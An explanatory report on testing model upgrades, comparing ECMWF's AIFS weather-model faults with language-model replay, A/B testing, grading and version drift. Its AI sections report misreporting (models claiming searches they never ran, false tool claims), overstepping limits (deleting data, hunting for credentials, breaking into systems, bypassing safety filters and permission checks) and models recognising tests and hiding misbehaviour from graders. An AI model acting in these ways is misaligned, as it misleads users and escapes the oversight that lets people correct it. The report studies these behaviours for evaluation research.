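Some downstream faults appear long after an upgrade. AIFS version 1.0 entered service in February 2025 and performed very well at first, but small blobs of rain later appeared on its maps, far from any real weather system. Pinnington (2026) calls this fault "Rain Pox" in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*.

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that at certain grid points, the model forecast rain day after day, even under high pressure with no cloud. The amounts were usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. The affected places always seemed to be the same, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain didn't appear in every forecast, and when it did, it could come at the start, middle or end of the 15 days, or throughout. If real rain was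 on the way, the model seemed to add the false rain to it.

AIFS version 1.0, the first version in service to take soil moisture as an input, had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rain. Rain wets the soil, so the two often occur together in the training data. A network that learns this correlation can apply it in the wrong direction and forecast rain because the soil is wet.

The developers had also given soil moisture too much weight in training, where the AIFS learns by reducing a weighted sum of squared errors. For version 1.1, they cut that weight by a factor of 100, so an error in soil moisture had to be ten times as large to count as much as before. They changed little else, and the false rain disappeared.

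ECMWF describes the new model's skill as "equivalent (but not identical)" to the old one's. ECMWF's *AIFS Single*, the public description of version 1.1, also reports no significant change in skill, while Pinnington mentions small improvements. A scorecard comparing the two versions would therefore have given little sign that one of them produced spurious rain. A rain map from the AIFS has more than 500,000 grid points, and a few bad ones hardly affect the average. Also, the comparison covered 2024, and for most of that year the IFS ran an older cycle, which may not have triggered the fault.

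Version 1.1 almost certainly entered service on 31 July 2025. A notice from ECMWF to its users gives that date and specifies the 06 UTC run, and the list of known issues also gives July. Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August, but their paper has another date wrong. Its abstract says version 1.1.0 has been in service since 25 February, which is when version 1.0 started. Version 1.0 was therefore in service for about five months, rather than six.

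### An emergency fix upstream

On 14 May 2025, between the two AIFS releases, ECMWF made an emergency fix to soil moisture in the IFS. It first told users in a July notice, where it apologised for the delay.

The two faults are very probably linked. Pinnington attributes the false rain both to the AIFS's mistaken connection between soil moisture and rain and to a change in the initial soil moisture when a new IFS cycle entered service. The remedy was to correct the IFS fields and retrain the AIFS. Pinnington doesn't name the cycle or date the correction, but the 14 May fix fits the description. The cycle was most likely 49r1, which entered service in November 2024 and, according to ECMWF, changed the error estimates used in the soil-moisture analysis. It also made the soil drier overall and its moisture more uneven from place to place.

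The false rain may have come from the way the IFS estimates soil moisture. Few live measurements of soil moisture exist, so data assimilation adjusts it to compensate for errors in the forecast temperature and humidity of the air above. ECMWF's *Other causes of errors in temperature and dew point at 2m* warns that these adjustments can leave the soil too wet even when no rain has fallen. A model that takes wet soil as a sign of rain could easily produce false rain in such cases. ECMWF was still investigating problems with the adjustments after Cycle 50r1 entered service.

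Retrospective runs could easily have missed the fault. Moldovan and colleagues evaluated the new AIFS on forecasts for 2023, when the IFS was running Cycles 47r3 and 48r1. If the fault appeared only with soil moisture from Cycle 49r1, those forecasts would not have revealed it. A developer can look for this kind of weakness by changing one input at a time, for example by making the soil wetter under a clear sky and checking whether the model forecasts rain.

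The records of the two faults are also hard to connect. The public description of AIFS version 1.1 lists only the training weight as the cause, and the notice about the IFS doesn't mention the AIFS. Yet any correction to the IFS's soil moisture also changed the input to AIFS version 1.0. A user who saw its forecasts change in mid-May would have found no new AIFS release to explain the change.

### Small breakages on the day of the switch

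Cycle 50r1 and AIFS version 2 also caused simpler problems, even though users had been able to test the new data for weeks beforehand. Users reported several of these problems on ECMWF's forum within a day or two of the switch on 12 May 2026.

One user noticed that the AIFS's open data started at longitude 0° instead of 180°. A program that finds places by their position in the file, without checking the coordinates, would have reported mid-Pacific weather for London. ECMWF hadn't intended the change and reversed it the next morning. Some atmospheric composition files also arrived with "test" in their names where users' programs expected "prod".

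Another user couldn't find the ensemble average of temperature in the AIFS data. A staff member checked the file for 240 hours ahead and found the average there. The user then sent an example for 300 hours ahead, and the averages turned out to be missing from every file beyond 240 hours. ECMWF regenerated them.

Downloads of selected variables also slowed. Staff at first attributed this to a long-standing weakness in the download software. The user then timed similar requests for a file from each cycle. The old cycle's file arrived at about 15 MB per second and the new one's at 0.4 MB per second. Keeping the old version available can therefore help find faults after the switch as well as before it.

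Gaps in the tests may explain some of these problems. Test files didn't follow the live schedule, and according to the ECMWF page for the AIFS ensemble, the ensemble's post-processed products weren't yet available for testing.

In another change, which ECMWF had announced in advance, AIFS file names went from capital to lower-case letters for some users, which is enough to stop a program that looks for the exact name. The day after the switch, ECMWF asked users to recreate saved charts of ensemble rain and ecPoint products because the old ones might not work properly. ECMWF also changed the definition of normal in its charts of unusual sea temperatures to one based on ERA5, so an anomaly could change even where the forecast temperature was the same.

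### Public lists of known faults

ECMWF keeps separate public lists of known forecasting issues for the IFS, AIFS Single and the AIFS ensemble. Each entry describes a fault and, in many cases, what ECMWF is doing about it. Recent changes are in green. ECMWF greys out faults that are no longer current but keeps them on the list because they still matter to anyone who studies old forecasts. Users can report new problems through a support website. ECMWF updated all three lists for the May 2026 upgrade.

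Many entries describe faults that an average score would hide. AIFS Single generally forecasts sunshine at the ground better than the IFS, but its errors around the Horn of Africa look larger and persistent. It also forecasts small amounts of rain in the Sahara on days when rain looks impossible, and sometimes rain without cloud. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists false patterns in pressure and temperature that can appear under high mountains in forecasts more than ten days ahead.

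The lists also record differences that may not be faults. In tests from February 2025, 56% of the world's rain in the IFS was convective, compared with 47% in AIFS Single, and ECMWF notes that it is hard to verify which figure is right. Users who switch from one model to the other need to know about the difference, whichever figure is right.

One old entry describes a downstream fault much like those of 2025 and 2026. Around 2014, ECMWF's products kept showing unusually cold winter weather over part of China. ECMWF traced this to the reforecasts it used to define normal. They took their snow depths from an older reanalysis, which had much less snow in the area than the live system. The deeper snow made the live forecasts colder, so even an ordinary winter looked colder than normal.

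The lists help people who read them, but they can't protect software that runs unattended. They also depend on ECMWF recording faults promptly. The July 2025 notice, which referred users to the IFS list for details of the soil-moisture problem, came about two months after the emergency fix.

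## Replaying past conversations and testing on live traffic

AI companies also archive many of the conversations that people have with their models. A company can give a candidate model the start of an old conversation, let it write the next reply, and measure how often it goes wrong. This is the closest equivalent of a retrospective run. For something like a parallel run, the company can send the candidate copies of live requests or let a small share of users talk to it.

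These tests are more limited for chat models than for weather models, because the choice of forecasting model doesn't affect the weather, whereas a user who gets a different reply will often write a different message back.

### From stored conversations to a failure rate

OpenAI first wrote about testing models on production conversations in December 2025 and now calls its method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

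The company starts by picking user messages at random from recent conversations, because the failure rate on difficult or suspicious conversations would be a poor guide to ordinary use. It keeps each conversation only up to the chosen message. Software then removes account details and other information that could identify the user.

Next, the candidate and the model in service should each write a new reply. Comparing the candidate's reply with the stored one can mislead, because a replay never reproduces the live service exactly. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each produced abusive content in about 37 of every 100,000 replies, but the rates in live service were 56 and 63. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's live record would have suggested that abuse would fall by a third, whereas comparing the two replays suggests almost no change, which is much closer to the small rise that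 followed.

A grading model then checks each reply against written descriptions of known faults. OpenAI used GPT-5 as the grader and tracked 20 faults, from sexual content to inventing web search results. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. A separate automated search looks for faults that aren't on the list. After the release, the company applies the same grading instructions to real conversations to check the forecast's accuracy.

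Replaying both models on the same conversations also removes the effect of changes in the users. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more while one version was in service than it changed from one version to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of this. A company that compared the old model in October with the new model in November would have the same problem as a weather centre that compared one model's summer forecasts with another's winter forecasts.

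### How the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in service | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
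| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search.

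Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

To decide whether to release a model, the company mainly needs to know which faults will become more common. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

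For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures, which gives common faults the most weight. Replay's gain on false claims about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a company doesn't know in advance which faults those will be.

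The timing also weakens the result. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and they weren't significantly better than either alternative. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from this second set, which the team couldn't have fitted to the outcomes, but which OpenAI didn't have when it decided to release the model.

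To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in service. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates. The differences between the replayed and real rates explained most of the largest errors, and without them no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the differences arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since corrected. When ECMWF moves a new cycle into production, it checks for this kind of problem by making sure that the numbers come out exactly the same.

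Replay can also reveal new faults. Calculator hacking, a fairly common fault, first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it in replayed conversations before the release. This is only one example, and it was found in hindsight. In OpenAI's experiments, replay couldn't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### The user's next message

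Suppose a user asked for a spreadsheet formula, the old model supplied one, and the user replied that it gave an error. In the replay, the candidate model instead asks which spreadsheet program the user has. The user's recorded reply no longer fits, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead.

OpenAI therefore regenerates only one reply per conversation. It can choose any reply, but the candidate then continues a conversation in which the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the candidate would have misled the user in its second reply, a replay of the tenth won't include the consequences.

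In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. There may still be an improvement for faults that build up slowly, even if there is none on average. With GPT-5.4, replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot occurred at a rate of 32.1 per 100,000, about three times the forecast of 10.6. Technical differences between the replay and the live service must explain part of this gap, because using old conversations never caused an error that large by itself. But those differences may not explain all of it.

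Another model can play the user and respond to whatever the candidate writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the grader checks every reply, not just the last. These tests can reveal faults that emerge late in a conversation, but because OpenAI makes the simulated users deliberately difficult, they can't show how often real users would meet those faults.

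### Agents that can't do the same job twice

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by editing files, sending email or paying bills. If a company replayed yesterday's request to pay an invoice and gave the candidate live access, the candidate would pay it again. The systems the agent works on may also have changed since the original request, so a fault it is asked to repair may no longer be there. An untested agent with live access could also do the damage the test is meant to prevent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems, including during security tests.

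OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. When the candidate tries to run a command or open a web page, the imitating model makes up a plausible response. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judging model a real and an imitated run side by side and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitating model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what random choice would produce.

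Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. By the coin-toss test described earlier, the gap is at least 39/√107, or 3.8 standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, a regression that a gate based only on the total would have missed.

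Anthropic has used a simpler method that avoids repeating dangerous actions. *Claude Code*, a page in an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the method. Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut each session just before that action. Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each continued from there, and a grading model judged whether the next action was destructive.

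Anthropic took sessions from both models. A test built only from Opus 4.6's failures would have included few situations that are especially hard for its successor, so almost any new model would have looked good on it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the summary, reports that Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of sessions. On a separate test of destructive actions, its failure rate was 0.8%, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

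### Shadow runs, A/B tests and staged releases

In a shadow run, the candidate answers copies of live requests while users see only the old model's replies. Because these requests are current, they include new topics and habits that an archive may lack. The run also shows whether the candidate answers quickly enough at the busiest time of day, much as a weather centre's parallel run shows whether a model can finish on schedule. If the candidate can use tools, the company has to block or simulate them; otherwise, two agents would act on the same request.

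After the first turn, a shadow run has the same weakness as replay, because each new message comes from a conversation with the old model. The candidate's own earlier replies are not part of that conversation, so the run can't show how its errors might accumulate. A weather centre's parallel run can show this, because the candidate weather model builds each analysis on its own previous forecast.

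An A/B test removes this limit, because some users talk only to the candidate. If the company assigns users at random, the two groups should differ only by chance. The company can then grade whole conversations as well as count ratings and complaints. If a service has ten million conversations a day and gives the candidate to 1% of its users, it gets about 100,000 conversations with the candidate each day. That is more than the 23,500 per version needed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

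However, one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has m conversations and the correlation between them is r, then n conversations carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the 100,000 are worth about 36,000. That is still enough in this example, provided that the grader makes few mistakes. Assigning conversations to the two models at random would avoid most of the problem, but the same person would then meet both models, and the company couldn't tell which of them had made the person use the service less.

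User ratings are a weaker measure than graded conversations, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an A/B test misled it. People can't mark down a false statement they believe, and a test that lasts a few days can't show what happens to someone who talks to the model for months.

In a staged release, the company gives the candidate to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The main purpose is to limit harm. With a failure rate of 0.2%, the service in the example would have 200 failures a day at the 1% stage, compared with 20,000 if it switched everyone at once.

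The first group is often a company's own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, and very rarely launching other agents with permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a test of a few thousand cases could miss it.

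Early users are seldom a random sample, though. Staff at an AI company write a lot of code and know how the model tends to behave. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a limited group of organisations got it first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Even if those organisations had few problems, a student or a small business might have more. A few days is also shorter than the four to twelve weeks that ECMWF's users had with the new systems in 2026, and it leaves little time to find a fault that only affects a task people do once a month.

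### Grading without an observed truth

Some language model tasks have a definite check, such as running a program to see whether it works, but most conversations can only be judged by a person or another model, either of which may be wrong.

OpenAI's comparison of forecast and real rates doesn't solve this, because the same grader produced both numbers. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie both in the replay and after the release, the forecast will still look accurate. The comparison shows how well replay predicts what the grader will flag. Weather centres have much the same problem when they score a model against its own analysis, but they can also check it against measurements from balloons and weather stations.

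Models used as graders can favour replies from related models. *Section 4b*, also from the summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models score a conversation higher when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It was clearer in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.6 in between. A company can remove this bias by not telling the grader who wrote the reply, but the grader may still prefer writing that resembles its own, which this test didn't measure.

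Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI, their employer. They acknowledge that the judge may have been "marking its own homework". When they replaced it with an older OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This is weak reassurance, because two judges from the same company could share a bias. The ranking also agreed with one from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed, on 53 of 55 pairs, which is more encouraging. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly measure a model's general quality rather than the serious failures that Petri was built to find.

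Length is another source of error, because a long answer has more chances to include something the grader is looking for. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, but GPT-5.5's answers were about 550 characters longer on average. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for answers below it. The adjusted scores are 56.5 and 57.0, which puts the newer model ahead. The adjustment would therefore reverse the decision of a company that released whichever model scored higher.

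Graders for dishonesty often rely on the model's written reasoning, since a false reply may not show whether the model knew it was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in their forecasts rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the grader missed because Astra's reasoning didn't reveal it.

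Users sometimes report whether an answer was right. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error and checks whether a new model repeats it, which gives the grader a specific error to look for. But an earlier model got all of these cases wrong, so the test is better at detecting fixes than regressions. To find regressions, a company also needs conversations in which users confirmed that the old answer worked.

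Graders also change, so to compare two versions, a company has to grade both again with the same grader. OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards generally aren't comparable with newer ones, because it has since revised its policies, graders and test sets.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike weather models, which do the same calculations whether or not they are being tested, language models may behave differently during a test. Their reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like a test, and a model that behaves well only when it detects such signs could pass the tests for release and then misbehave in service.

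This has already made some results hard to use. Anthropic said it didn't publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and it didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that the share of runs in which a model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of its training.

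The 2026 reports support the same conclusion. OpenAI wrote in March that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41–51% of its runs with GPT-6 Astra, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those runs wasn't substantial evidence about the model either way.

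Tests that use realistic conversations are much harder to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of conversations and tasks as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of the records from ordinary benchmarks and safety tests. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

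Replayed agent tasks are less convincing. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the coding replays and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. The imitated tools may have revealed the test, or Astra may be more likely to suspect one. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the whole improvement, but Astra could have noticed the test without writing so.

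### Conversations that a company can't replay

Weather observations contain little private information, and centres can keep them for decades, but conversations often contain medical details, family problems or a client's documents. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations from the enterprise version of ChatGPT, and requests that customers' own programs send to the model. They also left out conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them.

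Anthropic set similar limits in a 2026 pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude. It ran the analyses on about 250,000 conversations for each of three partners and excluded all data from business customers and from programs that call the model directly. For one partner, the evaluation organisation METR, it chose a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare how people used the coding tool before and after.

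Many of the downstream systems that an update can break belong to the customers whose data these projects exclude. A pre-release test that replays only consumer chats could therefore miss a format change that stops an insurer's claims software from working. To catch such a change, the insurer may have to keep and replay its own records.

Privacy protections also make it harder to check the graders. Somebody has to read at least a sample of conversations to know whether a grading model labels them correctly, but Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude, shows staff only summaries of general patterns.

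Outside researchers can use WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with the participants' consent. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of them with recent OpenAI models. According to Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. WildChat was least useful for forecasting faults that involve tools and long tasks, which people rarely gave to chatbots in 2023.

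## Experiments that compare successive language model versions

Outside researchers seldom have private conversations to replay on a new model, but they can ask two versions the same questions for as long as the company keeps both available. Their experiments show that much can change between versions even when the average score barely does, and sometimes even when the model's name stays the same.

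### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In 2023 OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave both versions of each model the same prompts on eight tasks. These are some of the results:

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
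| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Programs that passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Programs that passed without extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

(A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.)

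Many readers took an early version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that its behaviour had changed, which isn't the same as losing an ability. They argued that abilities come mainly from the base model, and that later fine-tuning affects which ones the model shows in response to a given prompt.

The early version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, so a change in the model's default guess looked like a severe loss of mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite.

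The results for code also fit their argument. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version passed more often than the March version, although the gain is uncertain because the test had only 50 problems.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the table shows the results with these included. The March version still did much better. But more than half of the composite numbers in the range they used are even, which makes them easy to recognise as composite, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a prime factor below 30.

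Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the results on happy numbers. Asking the March version to work step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, so it was evidently using the steps to calculate. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its replies averaged about ten characters. A different prompt might have restored the ability, but a customer who kept using a prompt that had worked in March would still have got wrong answers.

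Many individual answers also changed when the average score changed less. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its opinion on 1,506 survey questions, 27% of the answers changed between versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of them in March and 7.0% in June, so chance explains only a small part of the change between versions.

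### Gains on some questions and losses on others

Newer studies have repeated this kind of comparison with open models, which anyone can download and keep. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of each of four model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with the 2.2 points expected from random variation. The newer model did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

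The models were small, and Fan and colleagues used modified forms of four of the benchmarks. They also limited replies to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, even when the prompt asked for reasoning, so some of the changes may come from replies that were cut off. The 8-point average may not hold for large commercial models, but a safety score from one version is still weak evidence about the next.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared models question by question, asking each one the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the difference between models was larger than the noise between repeated answers. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with the newer model doing better on 306 questions and worse on 254. On half of the changed questions, the number of right answers out of ten differed by nine or more.

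When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, as many as 299 questions could appear to get worse, so the count of 254 doesn't show that losses were unusually common. But noise can't plausibly explain a question that goes from ten right answers to one or none. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had similar results, with a gain of 1.6 points and reliable changes on at least 21% of the questions.

The models also got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics but declined in law. A law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a worse model for its own work.

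Cacioli then checked how well an ordinary test, with one answer per question, would have detected the changes in Llama. It missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Using three answers per question would have been much more reliable and is feasible for most benchmarks.

### Changes under a fixed name

Customers can compare two versions of a model only if they know that both exist. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and talk to ChatGPT for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. They counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

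Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 through the API, the interface that customers' programs use, and compared the results with those from an earlier project that used the same opening prompts in August. Harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as helpful ones in August. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. A difference in method is unlikely to explain the change, because GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests.

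Customers could at least tell from the model's name, which ended in "latest", that it could change. But Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between the API and the ChatGPT website at the same point in time. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, even though OpenAI offered that API model for studying how the website behaves. Results from testing one can therefore be unreliable for predicting how the other behaves. OpenAI's own replays similarly differed from its live service.

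Two other studies from 2026 detected changes by asking the same questions repeatedly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Claude Sonnet 5 over 30 days. On six of those days, the model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of the usual January. What a model says about itself is unreliable, but on those days its comments were also 16% longer and it gave proposed political reforms lower scores. Its scores for presidents' actions hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

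*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model whose moral judgments depended partly on how the researchers phrased a yes-or-no question. They split this bias into components and measured them in June and August. By August, one component had halved and another was exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change. How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed, which suggests a change in the serving software.

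Most of this research does not state the smallest change its methods could detect, a weakness that weather centres would recognise. Kaplan points this out about several studies of drift, including those of Chen and Kirgis. Reversals as large as ChatGPT-5's are hard to attribute to noise, but smaller changes may be only noise.

### Training a new version to keep the old answers

Engineers first measured lost answers in image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls them negative flips and counts them as a share of all cases, while some later studies count them as a share of the cases the old model got right. In the earlier example with 2,000 questions, the rate is 4.0% by the first method and 4.4% by the second. The gap is much wider when the old model was weak, so rates from different studies aren't always comparable.

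In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce negative flips in language models. Many companies adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and have to train a new one when the general model changes. Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new adapter further, to match the new task model wherever the adapter predicted the next word correctly and the old task model wherever it was wrong.

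| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, compatible update | Negative flips, ordinary | Negative flips, compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, sentence completion | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, sentence completion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

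The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate, as with Llama. Part of the drop in negative flips comes from higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will fail on fewer of the questions the previous version answered correctly. But errors fell by about a quarter while negative flips fell by about 40%, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole drop.

The method lowered accuracy by three points in the update from Phi 1, which had solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems and so had few correct answers to preserve. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method could carry an old model's biases into the new one. They tested small models on single tasks, whereas a company updating a general chatbot would have to decide which of its many old behaviours to keep.

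Another method, described in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), tries to preserve the margin by which an image classifier favours the right answer over the alternatives. It reduced negative flips on two standard image collections with no loss of overall accuracy. Chat models are harder to train this way because, as *FlipGuard* (2024) explains, it is difficult to judge a reply's quality while training on people's preferences.

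A company could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested signals for identifying those requests, such as the new model's confidence and how differently the two versions rated the same answer. The best signal depended on the task and the update.

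Among multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right, the new model's confidence correctly distinguished a question it got wrong from one it got right 82–85% of the time. In service, however, nobody knows which questions the old model would get right. When the researchers dropped that restriction, the figure fell to 59–63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong.

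Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model in three trials. Only the trial with Google's Gemma on programming problems brought a clear net gain, of about three problems out of 164. In the other two, going back to the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered. Gains this small would make the cost of running two models hard to justify.

### Prompts and parsers that stop working

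Many programs use a parser to extract the part they need from a language model's reply. The parser can fail even if the answer is right. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put its answer in square brackets in a specified form. The March version did so 99.5% of the time, but the June version did so 0.5% of the time because it started the word inside the brackets with a capital letter.

An update can also repair a program by accident. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program whose parser required a particular format. With the March version of GPT-4, which sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, the program gave the expected answer 1.2% of the time. With the June version, it did so 37.8% of the time.

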